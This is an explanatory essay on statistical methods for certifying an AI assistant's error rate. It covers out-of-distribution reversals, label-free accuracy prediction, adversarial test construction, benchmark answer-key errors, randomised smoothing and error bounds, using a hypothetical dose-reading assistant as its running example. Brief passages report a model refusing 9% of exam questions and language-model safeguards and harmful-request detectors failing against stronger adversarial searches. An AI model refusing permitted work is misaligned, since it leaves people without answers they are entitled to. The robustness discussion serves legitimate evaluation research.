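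Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such cases in standard test sets. Their method, OODSelect, starts with a table that records which models got which out-of-distribution items right. It then searches for a set of *S* items on which the models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so the method gives each item a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps to minimise

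correlation + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

The correlation is between the models' probit accuracies on in-distribution data and on the weighted items. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that models that do better on in-distribution data tend to do worse on the weighted items. The other term keeps the total weight close to *S*, and λ controls how strictly.

Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each task. They used 60% of the models to choose the items and another 20% to pick the settings for the search, then measured the correlation on the remaining 20%.

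The largest reversal was in chest X-rays. The researchers trained models on four collections to detect whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth collection of 71,433 images. Across the whole fifth collection, the correlation between the models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on the new images was 0.86. On a chosen subset of 55,000 images (77%), it was −0.60. The paper's full results give −0.46 for a subset of that size, so the strength of the reversal is less certain than its direction.

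The next table uses the full results to show, for each task, the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues count as a clear reversal (a correlation of −0.3 or below). Each subset has two controls of the same size, one with items chosen at random and one with the items the models got wrong most often.

| Task | All items | Share in subset | OODSelect | Random items | Most-missed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
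| Chest X-rays, new collection | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments, other groups of people | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Tumour images, new hospital | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Animal photographs, new camera | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| Objects, from other styles to sketches | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

The random control shows that using fewer items doesn't cause a reversal. The most-missed control tests whether OODSelect has simply collected difficult or wrongly labelled items. Difficulty may play some part, because the correlation on the 7,500 most-missed X-rays was −0.44. But the correlation was −0.98 on the same number of images chosen by OODSelect, and at 55,000 images the most-missed control showed no reversal.

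Better models tended to have lower average accuracy on the subset containing 77% of the X-rays, but they could still have handled many of those images well. The positive correlation for the whole collection depended on the other 23%.

On the tumour images, the correlation is 0.80 when calculated from the models' scores but 0.48 when calculated from their ranks. The higher figure seems to contradict Miller and colleagues, who found no precise linear trend for a new hospital. However, a wide gap between weak and strong models can produce a high correlation even if the strong models are in no particular order. A company choosing among several good versions needs to know how they rank.

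### Would any search find a reversal?

A search through tens of thousands of items might find, by luck, a set on which better models do worse. Salaudeen and colleagues answer that a reversal caused by luck in the models used to choose the items shouldn't carry over to other models, yet the reversals did. In the X-ray task, the reversal was weaker but still present when the two groups contained different model families. The search also didn't always find much. In the sketch task, it found a reversal on only 6% of the images, and the rank correlation there was still positive, at 0.35.

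This is good evidence that the reversals are not accidents of particular models. The evidence about the images is less complete, because the researchers split only the models into groups. They tested the new models on the same X-rays that the search had selected. The results show that many models share a weakness on those X-rays, but not how common the weakness would be in next year's X-rays from the same hospital. To find out, a tester could use half the images to describe the kind that reveals the weakness, then look for that kind in the other half.

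The selected images were hard to describe. The X-ray subset contained modestly more cases in one category of pleural disease, which affects the lining of the lungs (68% against 61%). For other tasks, the researchers asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart, and got inconsistent answers. Wrong labels could also cause a reversal, because a better model can be marked wrong for giving the right answer. The most-missed control makes this less likely to be the main explanation but doesn't rule it out.

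Vision-language models that hadn't been trained on these tasks showed no reversal, with correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected images. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the models are robust, because both sets of images may have been unfamiliar to them, or both may have been in their training data. The company fine-tuned the dose reader, so it is safer to compare its versions separately on each type of letter.

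### Predicting accuracy without correct answers

The 41st hospital could easily supply thousands of letters without having pharmacists read them. Two methods from 2022 are designed to estimate accuracy from such unlabelled data.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues introduced *agreement on the line*, which predicts accuracy on new data from how often pairs of models give the same answer. The tester can measure this agreement without knowing the right answers. The tester plots each pair's agreement on familiar data against its agreement on the new data, again with probit scales. When accuracy follows a line, agreement often follows one with nearly the same slope and intercept, so the tester can fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy. If pairs of assistants gave the line z_new = 0.9 × z_old − 0.2, the company would predict 98.3% accuracy on the new letters for the version that scored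 99.5% on familiar data, without checking any of the new letters.

The pattern depends on how the models differ. Saxena, Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning one pretrained model several times reliably produced it when each run started with a different random final layer, but not when the runs differed only in the order or selection of training examples.

*Average thresholded confidence*, from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, needs only one model and its confidence in each answer. Suppose the assistant reads 99% of development letters correctly. The tester finds the confidence level, say 0.62, that the assistant exceeds on 99% of all development letters. If it exceeds 0.62 on only 96% of the new hospital's letters, the predicted accuracy there is 96%. The method assumes that the share of letters above the threshold still roughly matches the share read correctly at the new hospital.

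Neither method can work for every shift, as the earlier example of oral morphine shows. Suppose two hospitals write exactly the same letters, 3% of which leave out the strength of the morphine, but the first stocks the ordinary solution and the second the concentrate. When the strength is missing, the assistant always assumes the ordinary solution, and it makes no other mistakes, so its error rate is 0% at the first hospital and 3% at the second. Any method that uses only the letters and the assistant's answers must make the same prediction for both hospitals, so it will be wrong by at least 1.5 percentage points at one of them.

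The methods can also fail when the rule for right answers stays the same. If every version of the assistant uses the same shortcut and reports the first number after the drug's name, they will all agree on the tablet strength, perhaps with high confidence, because of that shortcut. Garg and colleagues showed that estimating accuracy on unlabelled data is in general as hard as finding the best possible predictor for those data, so every such method depends on an assumption about the shift, stated or not.

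### Describing what each question demands

The methods so far compare whole datasets. Another approach places models and tests on a common scale of ability and difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a single number for each model's capability, C, and another for each benchmark's difficulty, D. They predict the score as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and α sets how steeply a benchmark's scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

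They fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, but this measures how well the method fits scores it has already used. A single number for overall capability also misses differences in what models are good at. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A company that relied on overall capability could therefore choose the wrong model for its task.

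*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 scales and rates every question separately. The rated collection, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and finding relevant information, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two rate how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. The predictions also use a separate measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

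Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people should be able to answer a question one level higher. GPT-4o rated the questions using written descriptions and examples of each level. On a sample of 900 ratings, its agreement with a consensus of human raters averaged 0.86, and scores above 0.7 usually count as good.

A model's *ability* on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale. Unlike an average score, ability shouldn't change when testers add more hard questions. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of one set of science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would have lowered its score to below 40% but left its ability at 4.3.

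The scales also help to explain why one model can score very differently on two mathematics tests. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K and 13.3% on the harder section of a mathematical olympiad test. Its quantitative reasoning ability was 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands about level 2, while the olympiad questions often demand level 4 or 5 on several scales.

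### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each of 15 language models. Each predictor uses a question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering it correctly. They tested the predictors on new questions from familiar tasks, then on whole tasks and whole benchmarks left out of the predictors' training.

AUROC here measures how well the predictor separates the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. The figures are averages weighted towards the more accurate models.

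| Questions | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

On familiar tasks, a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of each question had about the same AUROC as the predictor that used ratings. Its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks, and on new benchmarks it fell much more than that of the ratings-based predictor. The ratings therefore generalise better than patterns in the wording, but they also become less useful as the questions become less familiar. Zhou and colleagues attribute this decline partly to the limited range of demands in their 20 benchmarks and to a shortage of very hard questions.

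The calibration error is the more serious problem for the company. An average gap of 4 points is small for a model that gets half its questions right, but it is four times the 1% error rate the company has promised. Ability scores have a similar limitation because they mark the difficulty level at which a model succeeds half the time. If success follows an S-shaped curve and each extra level divides the odds of success by about 7.4, a model reaches 99% success 2.3 levels below its ability. If each level divides the odds by only 2.7, the model reaches 99% success 4.6 levels below. Two assistants with the same ability score can therefore differ greatly in how reliably they read easy letters.

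The choice of questions may also make prediction look easier than it would be in a hospital. ADeLe covers only text and leaves out tasks with long answers or several valid ones. About 12% of the questions were also removed at one stage because two grading models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a later post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, uses the same ratings to compare the abilities of 21 language models over time. At least one model now exceeds level 5 on every scale, but the collection has no questions rated above 5, so ability scores above that level are extrapolations. The post also notes that the ability scores treat a question rated 5 on one scale and low on the rest the same as one rated 5 on all of them, though the second is probably harder. It doesn't test whether ADeLe's predictions of success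 hold for the newer models.

### Using predictions in a certificate

A prediction can enter a certificate if the tester checks it against randomly chosen letters from the population the certificate covers. Survey statisticians do this with a *difference estimator*:

estimated error rate = average prediction for all letters + average of (actual − predicted) for the checked letters

The actual value is 1 for a letter with a wrong dose and 0 otherwise. Suppose a predictor gives an average error rate of 0.6% for a hospital's 10,000 letters. Pharmacists check 1,000 of them at random and find errors in 1.1%, compared with a predicted 0.7% for the same letters. Adding the difference of 0.4 percentage points to the original 0.6% gives a corrected estimate of 1.0%. The prediction alone would have put the hospital well within the limit, but the corrected estimate is at the limit, before the company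 has allowed for chance.

This estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is poor, provided the tester fixed the predictor before seeing the check's results. A good predictor makes the estimate more precise, but for rare errors the gain is usually small, because the assistant will read even most of the "risky" letters correctly. The company still has to pay to check nearly as many letters as it would without the predictor.

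A certificate can also include reweighted error rates from a shared sample, if the company has checked the assumption behind them on some letters from each hospital. An accuracy line taken from other hospitals has not been checked this way at the 41st hospital. Neither have predictions from agreement, confidence or ADeLe ratings if nobody has read any of that hospital's letters.

Those predictions can still help the company decide where to send its pharmacists. It could start with hospitals where the assistant's versions disagree most, and with letters rated higher than any already tested. Pharmacists should also check some letters chosen at random, because versions that share a shortcut agree confidently and the ratings may not reveal the problem. The company should check more letters if confidence drops suddenly after deployment, but it shouldn't stop checking just because confidence is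 steady. The 41st hospital should stay outside the certificate until pharmacists have checked a random sample of its letters.

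## Searching for inputs that make the model fail

If the assistant gets 0.5% of letters wrong, pharmacists who read random letters will find about one wrong letter in every 200 they read. Searching for inputs that cause errors is much quicker. Testers do this in three ways, and the resulting scores mean different things.

| Practice | With the dose reader | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
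| Filtering | Run an assistant on 10,000 existing letters and keep those it misreads | How well a model does where the filtering assistant failed |
| Writing against a model | Pharmacists write letters until an assistant makes a mistake | How well a model does on the mistakes these writers found in that assistant |
| Automated search | A program rewords each letter thousands of times without changing the dose, looking for a wrong answer | The share of letters for which this search, with this much effort, found no error |

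None of these scores is an error rate for the 40 hospitals, because testers used a model's answers to choose the test letters. Comparing models by these scores can also be unfair.

### Errors that disappear on a second run

Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. A tester runs it once, and it misses about 500. The tester keeps those questions as a hard test, on which the model's recorded score is 0%. If the tester runs the model on them again, it gets about half right, because they were no harder than the others and it had missed them by chance.

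This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of items chosen for an extreme result to give a less extreme one next time. It also made the photographs in ImageNetV2 less clear than their first ratings suggested, and a company that picks the best of many models by their test scores tends to overestimate that model for the same reason. Filtering again doesn't help in the simple case. The model will miss about 250 questions twice and 125 three times, and it will still get about half of those 125 right on the next run.

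Real errors are usually a mixture of permanent and intermittent ones. Suppose the assistant always misreads 40 letters out of 10,000, misreads another 120 half the time, and reads the rest correctly. One run produces about 100 errors, 40 permanent and 60 intermittent, for an error rate of 1%. The assistant's score on those 100 letters is 0% on that run and about 30% on a second run, when it reads about 30 of them correctly. If the tester keeps only letters that the assistant misread four times in a row, about 48 remain, and it reads about 4 of them correctly on a fifth run, a score of 8%. The score on its own errors therefore depends on how the tester selects and reruns them, even though the assistant's overall error rate stays at 1%.

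A tester should therefore choose the letters with one run and score the model with another. The second run also shows roughly how many of the errors are permanent, which matters for repairs because voting can't remove permanent errors.

### Filtering with one model and scoring another

A second run corrects for bad luck, but the test is still biased against the model used to choose the items. Suppose three assistants each misread 100 letters out of 10,000, and each repeats its own errors on every run. The tester keeps the 100 letters that assistant A misreads.

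| Assistant | Errors in all 10,000 letters | Errors in the 100 kept letters | Score on the kept letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| B, built on the same pretrained model as A | 100 | 60 | 40% |
| C, built on a different one | 100 | 10 | 90% |

The assistants are equally accurate, so the scores show only how far each one shares A's weaknesses.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this bias in a controlled experiment. They used AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy items from a dataset, and adapted it to filter test data:

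1. Fine-tune the filtering model on a small part of the training data, then use it to turn every item into an embedding.
2. Split the training items at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on the embeddings in one part, and have it predict the answers to the other training items and to all the test items.
3. Work out what share of the predictions for each item were right, and remove the items for which that share reaches a set threshold.
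4. Repeat with the remaining items until a round removes only a few.

The test items never train the classifiers. With most filtering models, the first round alone removed more than half of them.

Phang and colleagues filtered four datasets with each of 18 models, then scored 18 separately fine-tuned models on every filtered set. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test data from MNLI, the inference task that HANS was built to probe. After the strongest filter, none scored above 45%. Random guessing would score about 33%, because MNLI has three possible answers.

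The ranking of the models also changed with the filter. Part of this was probably noise, since the strongest filters left all the MNLI scores between 35% and 45%, where a few answers can move a model several places. On two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, scores stayed further above chance and the better models still tended to rank higher, though their exact order depended on the filter.

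Nearly every tested model that came from the same pretrained model as the filter fell several places, apart from the weakest, which had no room to fall, and none rose. Noise doesn't explain this pattern. The researchers had fine-tuned the filter and the tested model separately, so shared pretraining was enough to cause it. If the company collects letters that its earlier versions misread, a rival product built on a different pretrained model will probably look better on them than it should.

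Filtering also favoured items whose labels were disputed. Five people had labelled each MNLI test item, and at least three had to agree. The stronger the filter, the less the labellers agreed about the items it kept. They agreed strongly about the items removed in the first round. Low agreement can mean that an item is difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Phang and colleagues suggest that combining several filtering models might spread the harm more fairly, but point out that this wouldn't solve the problem of low agreement, because every filter favoured disputed items.

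These models are old and small, with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and most classify text rather than generate it. The effects could be much larger or smaller in current models. A tester who filters with a current model should measure the bias again, for instance by filtering with two unrelated models and checking whether both produce the same ranking.

### Writing items until a model fails

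People can also write new items while a model answers them and keep the ones it gets wrong. ANLI, a 2020 test of the same inference task, came from three rounds of this process. The model was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the other two.

When Phang and colleagues ran their own models on ANLI, most scored about as well as guessing on the later two rounds, so the items were hard even for models that had not been used to write them. RoBERTa-Large scored well below guessing. A model that guesses should still be right a third of the time, so a lower score suggests the writers had collected this model's particular mistakes. The evidence is weaker than for filtering, because only two of the tested models had been used as opponents when such datasets were written.

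How much a test lowers scores depends on the rule for keeping questions. For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues gave each original question to five models, four times each, and kept it if at least one attempt failed. If each attempt independently has a 97% chance of success, the chance of at least one failure in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%, so nearly half of such questions would be kept. Leading models can therefore get nearly every attempt right on a test built from questions that each produced at least one failure.

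### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), an academic test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, had a much stricter rule. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions for a share of $500,000 in prizes, and they had to try each question on a panel of leading models before submitting it. Every model had to get the question wrong if it called for a short written answer, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed.

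The writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and the panel failed about 13,000 questions. Expert reviewers and the organisers reduced these to 2,500. The panel's success on the rest isn't a useful score either, since the writers were looking for hard questions and could rework any that the panel got right.

The table shows the scores at launch in early 2025.

| Model | On the screening panel? | Score |
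|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

The test's design largely guaranteed low scores for the models on the panel. They scored above zero mainly because their answers vary from run to run, which is regression to the mean again, and because the rule for multiple-choice questions was looser. Phan and colleagues describe the low scores as "partially by design" and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. But the models outside the panel also did badly, so the questions were also hard for the models of the time.

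The selection also affects confidence scores. Phan and colleagues had each model rate its confidence in its answers and found that most were far too confident, which they interpret as a sign that the models make things up. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 answers and gets 800 right. If a tester keeps only the 200 questions it missed, its confidence on them is still 80%, but its accuracy is zero. Some of the overconfidence on the exam must have come from the screening, at least for the panel models.

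Scores have since risen a lot. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the record on 12 February 2026 was 48.4%, by Gemini 3 Deep Think. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports a later record of 53% for Claude Fable 5, even though it refused to answer 9% of the questions. Newer models have an advantage because nobody screened the questions against them, but this can explain only a small part of the rise, since the launch models outside the panel had the same advantage and scored between 3% and 13%. Contamination may also explain some of the rise, because the questions have been public since 2025.

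### Wrong answers in the answer key

Screening that keeps only the questions models fail will keep nearly every question whose official answer is wrong, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Suppose 300 of 10,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the models solve 85% of the other 9,700. The screen keeps all 300 faulty questions and 1,455 sound ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 3% to 17%.

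Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam could skip fully checking a solution if it would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues later had experts audit samples of 200 questions and removed or revised questions with similar faults. They estimated that experts would still disagree with the official answer to 15.4% of the public questions. In a separate check of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18% when several reviewers and the question's author discussed each dispute, and 25% when a single reviewer's disagreement was enough to count.

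In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so not all of the 1,143 had faulty answers. The faulty answers were usually incorrect rather than incomplete or badly formatted.

The corrections typically raised scores by 7 to 10 percentage points on the whole exam, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had changed. On those questions, GPT-5.2 went from 14.4% to 52.5%. The models' ranking on the whole exam barely changed, so the faulty answers had distorted the scores much more than the ranking. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find errors and suggest repairs, although experts made the final decisions. Some of the gain could therefore come from corrections that are biased towards the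 answers models tend to give.

The same thing would happen to the errors collected from the dose-reading assistant. If the pharmacists misread 0.3% of letters, and the assistant reads those correctly but misreads 0.5% of the others, more than a third of its apparent errors are the pharmacists' mistakes. Fresh pharmacists should re-read every letter the search turns up before anyone adds it to a test. They should also re-read some letters the assistant appeared to get right, because correcting only its apparent errors can only improve its score. They shouldn't know which letters are which.

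### What a failed search proves

In automated search, the tester sets limits on how far an input may change, and a program looks for a change within those limits that makes the model fail. For a discharge letter, the program might add typing errors, reorder paragraphs or swap one abbreviation for another. The usual score is the share of inputs for which the search finds no failure.

One confirmed error proves that the model can fail within those limits. A search that finds no errors is much weaker evidence, because the result depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose one in every 1,000 permitted rewordings of a letter leads to a wrong dose. Testing 100 random rewordings gives about a 10% chance of finding an error, and testing 5,000 gives about a 99% chance. If all the company's letters were like this, the shorter search would wrongly pass about 90% of them as safe, and the longer one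 about 1%. More sophisticated searches choose each new input based on the model's earlier responses, but even they can miss a rare failure, as the theorem on hidden failures implies.

Research on image recognition shows that a failed search can be misleading. Changes to an image that people can hardly see can make a model misclassify it, and researchers have published many defences against this. Most searches for such changes follow the *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each pixel would alter the model's output. Some defences only made the gradient uninformative, so the searches failed even though the damaging changes still existed.

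In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a standard test that runs four different searches on each image, one of which doesn't use gradients. They applied it to more than 50 published models, and all but one had lower accuracy than the developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, similarly found that several safeguards for language models held up well against weaker searches but failed badly against a stronger one. Passing AutoAttack is better evidence of robustness than passing a single search, but there may still be inputs that make the model fail and that none of the four searches found.

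### A guarantee around one input

*Randomised smoothing* replaces the search with a proof. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. The noisy copies of a slightly changed image will look much like those of the original, so the vote can shift only by a limited amount.

To calculate how far, let *p* be the chance that the model classifies a noisy copy of the original correctly. The noise follows a bell curve with spread σ in every pixel value, and the change moves the image by a distance *d* (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values). After the change, the chance of a correct answer on a noisy copy is at least

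Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. As Chen and colleagues note, this result goes back to Cohen and colleagues in 2019. The proof considers every possible classifier with the same *p* and finds the worst one, which makes all its mistakes on the noisy images that the change makes relatively more common. The real model can't do worse than that, so the tester needs to know nothing else about it.

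The vote stays correct as long as this chance is above one half, which gives a guaranteed distance of

d < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the guarantee reaches a distance of 1.16. Nobody knows *p* exactly, so the tester estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses the lowest value compatible with the results. The table shows the guaranteed distance at 99% confidence if the model classifies every copy correctly.

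| Noisy copies | Lowest compatible p | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95.5% | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 99.95% | 1.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9995% | 2.22 |

Going from 10,000 noisy copies to a million extends the guaranteed distance by only a third. The distances are also small. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is enough to change every value by about two thirds of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. The guarantee covers only the system that votes, so the finished product would also have to classify many noisy copies of every image.

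### Smoothing text

Words aren't numbers, so the noise has to take another form, such as hiding each token with probability β. The distance *d* is then the number of tokens that somebody replaces. If the noise happens to hide all the replaced tokens, which it does with probability β^d, the noisy copies of the original and the changed text are identical. Everything else could go wrong, so the guarantee is

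chance of a correct answer after the change ≥ p − (1 − β^d)

This has to stay above one half for a majority vote. Even if the assistant read every noisy copy perfectly, the system would have to hide more than 50% of the tokens to protect against one replacement and more than 71% to protect against two, but no assistant could read the doses in a letter with half its words missing.

Chen and colleagues got a useful guarantee for an easier task, recognising harmful requests. They tested a detector built on GPT-4o with 50 requests and a million noisy copies of each. Each copy had about 10% of its tokens replaced at random, which gives slightly better guarantees than hiding them. On average, the detector was guaranteed, with 99% confidence, to keep flagging a request after any change to about two tokens (2.02). That confidence applies to each request separately, not to all 50 jointly.

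The result depends on an extremely sensitive detector, which flags a request if as few as 46 in a million noisy copies look harmful. When Chen and colleagues recalculated some of their results with the threshold at 10% or 50%, the average guaranteed distance fell to zero. A detector can use such a low threshold if it almost never flags harmless requests, but a dose reader has to pick one answer out of many.

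A guarantee should also allow only a limited amount of change. Chen and colleagues judged that their requests could lose an average of only 2.12 tokens before some change removed the harmful meaning. In a discharge letter, replacing "5" with "50" changes a single token and should change the assistant's answer. An assistant guaranteed to give the same answer after any one-token change would therefore get some doses wrong. The company would have to limit the guarantee to parts of the letter that can't affect the dose, such as the patient's address.

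Even then, each guarantee would cover one letter and its close variants. To extend the result to the 40 hospitals, the company would have to repeat the calculation for a random sample of letters. A sample of 1,000 letters, at a million copies each, would take a billion readings.

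## Turning test results into an error bound

The company has to check a random sample of letters to support its promise that at most 1% contain a wrong dose. The sample gives a measured error rate, and the company has to work out how much higher the true rate could be.

### When pharmacists find no errors

Suppose pharmacists check *n* letters, drawn independently and at random, and every dose is right. If the true error rate is *p*, each letter has a 1 − *p* chance of being right, so the chance that all *n* are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assistant with a 3% error rate would get 100 letters right only 4.8% of the time, but one with a 1% error rate would do so 37% of the time. Finding no mistakes in 100 letters is therefore good evidence against an error rate of 3% but poor evidence against 1%.

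The 95% error bound is the rate at which the chance of a clean result is exactly 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n.

| Independent letters, all correct | 95% error bound |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

The exact minimum is 299 letters for "at most 1%" and 29,956 for "at most 0.01%". A limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many letters.

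The 95% confidence level means that a company using the method on many assistants would set the bound below the true error rate for at most 5% of them. It doesn't mean that this particular assistant has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on how common assistants that meet the limit were before the test.

Some formulas replace 0.05 with another figure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-sided version, which splits the permitted 5% between an upper and a lower limit. With no errors, its upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n, so a claim of "at most 1%" needs 368 error-free letters. The company promises only an upper limit, so it can use 0.05, as long as it decides this before the test.

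### When they find some

The same reasoning works if the pharmacists find *x* errors. The bound is now the error rate at which *x* or fewer errors would turn up only 5% of the time. It is the value of *p* that solves

Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k = 0, 1, …, x

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* letters out of *n*. This is the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. It has no simple formula when *x* is above zero, but any statistics package will compute it.

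| Errors found | Independent letters needed for a bound of 1% | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.48% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 0.59% |

The 299-letter test is the shortest, but a good assistant will usually fail it. If an assistant's true error rate is 0.5%, half the promised limit, the chance of 299 letters without an error is only 22%. A test of 6,000 letters allows up to 47 errors, and the same assistant would almost certainly pass it. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.8% also meets the limit, but it would pass the larger test only about half the time.

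The company has to fix the number of letters in advance, because each row of the table is valid only for a test planned that way. If the company checks 299 letters, finds one error, and carries on to 473 in the hope of finding no more, a bad assistant gets two chances to pass. If the true error rate is exactly 1%, this raises the chance of passing from 5.0% to 7.6%, and a third attempt would raise it further.

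### Why related letters count for less

These formulas assume that one letter's result gives no information about the next. Letters from the same template break that assumption, since an assistant that misreads one will probably misread others.

The usual measure of this is the *intraclass correlation*, ρ. It is 0 if letters in the same group are no more alike in their results than letters from different groups, and 1 if every letter in a group has the same result. Take a group of *k* letters, each with variance *v* in its result. The variance of their total is

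kv + k(k − 1)ρv = kv · [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If the letters were independent, the variance of their sum would be *kv*. Correlation between them multiplies this by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, which is called the *design effect*. Dividing the number of letters by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose a tester fills in each of 100 templates in 30 ways, making 3,000 items, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 3,000 items carry about as much information as 194 independent ones. If the assistant gets them all right, the error bound is about 1.5% instead of 0.10%. Generating more items from the same templates hardly helps, because the effective sample size can't exceed 100/0.5, or 200.

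The tester can't estimate ρ from a clean test, because there are no errors to cluster. The tester can take a value from earlier tests of similar items, or assume the worst case, ρ = 1, and count each template as a single item. Under the worst-case assumption, 100 clean templates give a bound of 3.0%.

### The bound for the dose-reading assistant

Suppose the company draws 150 letters at random from each of the 40 hospitals, and the assistant gets 30 of the 6,000 wrong, a measured error rate of 0.5%. Assume for now that all the hospitals write the same number of letters.

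| Correlation within hospitals | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent letters) | 1 | 6,000 | 0.68% |
| 0.02 | 3.98 | 1,508 | 0.92% |
| 0.03 | 5.47 | 1,097 | 1.01% |

The bounds with correlation are approximate because they come from putting the effective sample size and a proportionally reduced number of errors into the Clopper–Pearson formula. With an average error rate of 0.5%, even a correlation of 0.02 means that the hospitals' true error rates have a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so most hospitals would have almost no errors and a few would have error rates of several percent.

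For a claim about these 40 hospitals only, the company can use the 0.68% bound. The sample includes every one of them, so differences between hospitals don't widen the bound. This requires drawing letters at random within each hospital. If a hospital supplied all 150 from one ward in one week, the letters would share an author or a template, and the company would need a higher bound even for the 40.

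The 0.92% applies to a claim that the average error rate is below 1% across a larger group of hospitals, including ones that haven't signed up. That claim is justified only if the 40 hospitals are a random sample of the larger group, but they chose to buy the assistant, perhaps because they have newer computer systems and tidier letters. A design effect doesn't correct for this selection, so the company should limit its certificate to those 40.

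Even a random sample of hospitals wouldn't establish the error rate at the next one. Suppose the company knew for certain that all 40 met the 1% limit. If each hospital counts as one test item, the formula for a test with no failures gives 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2%, so up to 7.2% of the hospitals in the larger group could still be over the limit.

Unequal hospital sizes also loosen the bound. If one hospital writes a quarter of all the letters and the other 39 write equal shares of the rest, the company has to weight that hospital's 150 letters much more heavily than letters from the others. The effective sample size falls to about 1,950, and a weighted error rate of 0.5% gives a bound of roughly 0.85%.

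None of these bounds applies to an individual hospital. If all 30 errors came from one hospital, its error rate would be 20%, but the bound for all 40 hospitals together would still be 0.68%. For a hospital with no errors in its 150 letters, the bound is 2.0%, twice the promised limit. If the company wants 95% confidence that all 40 hospitals' bounds hold at once and divides the remaining 5% equally among them, the bound for a hospital with no errors rises to 4.4%.

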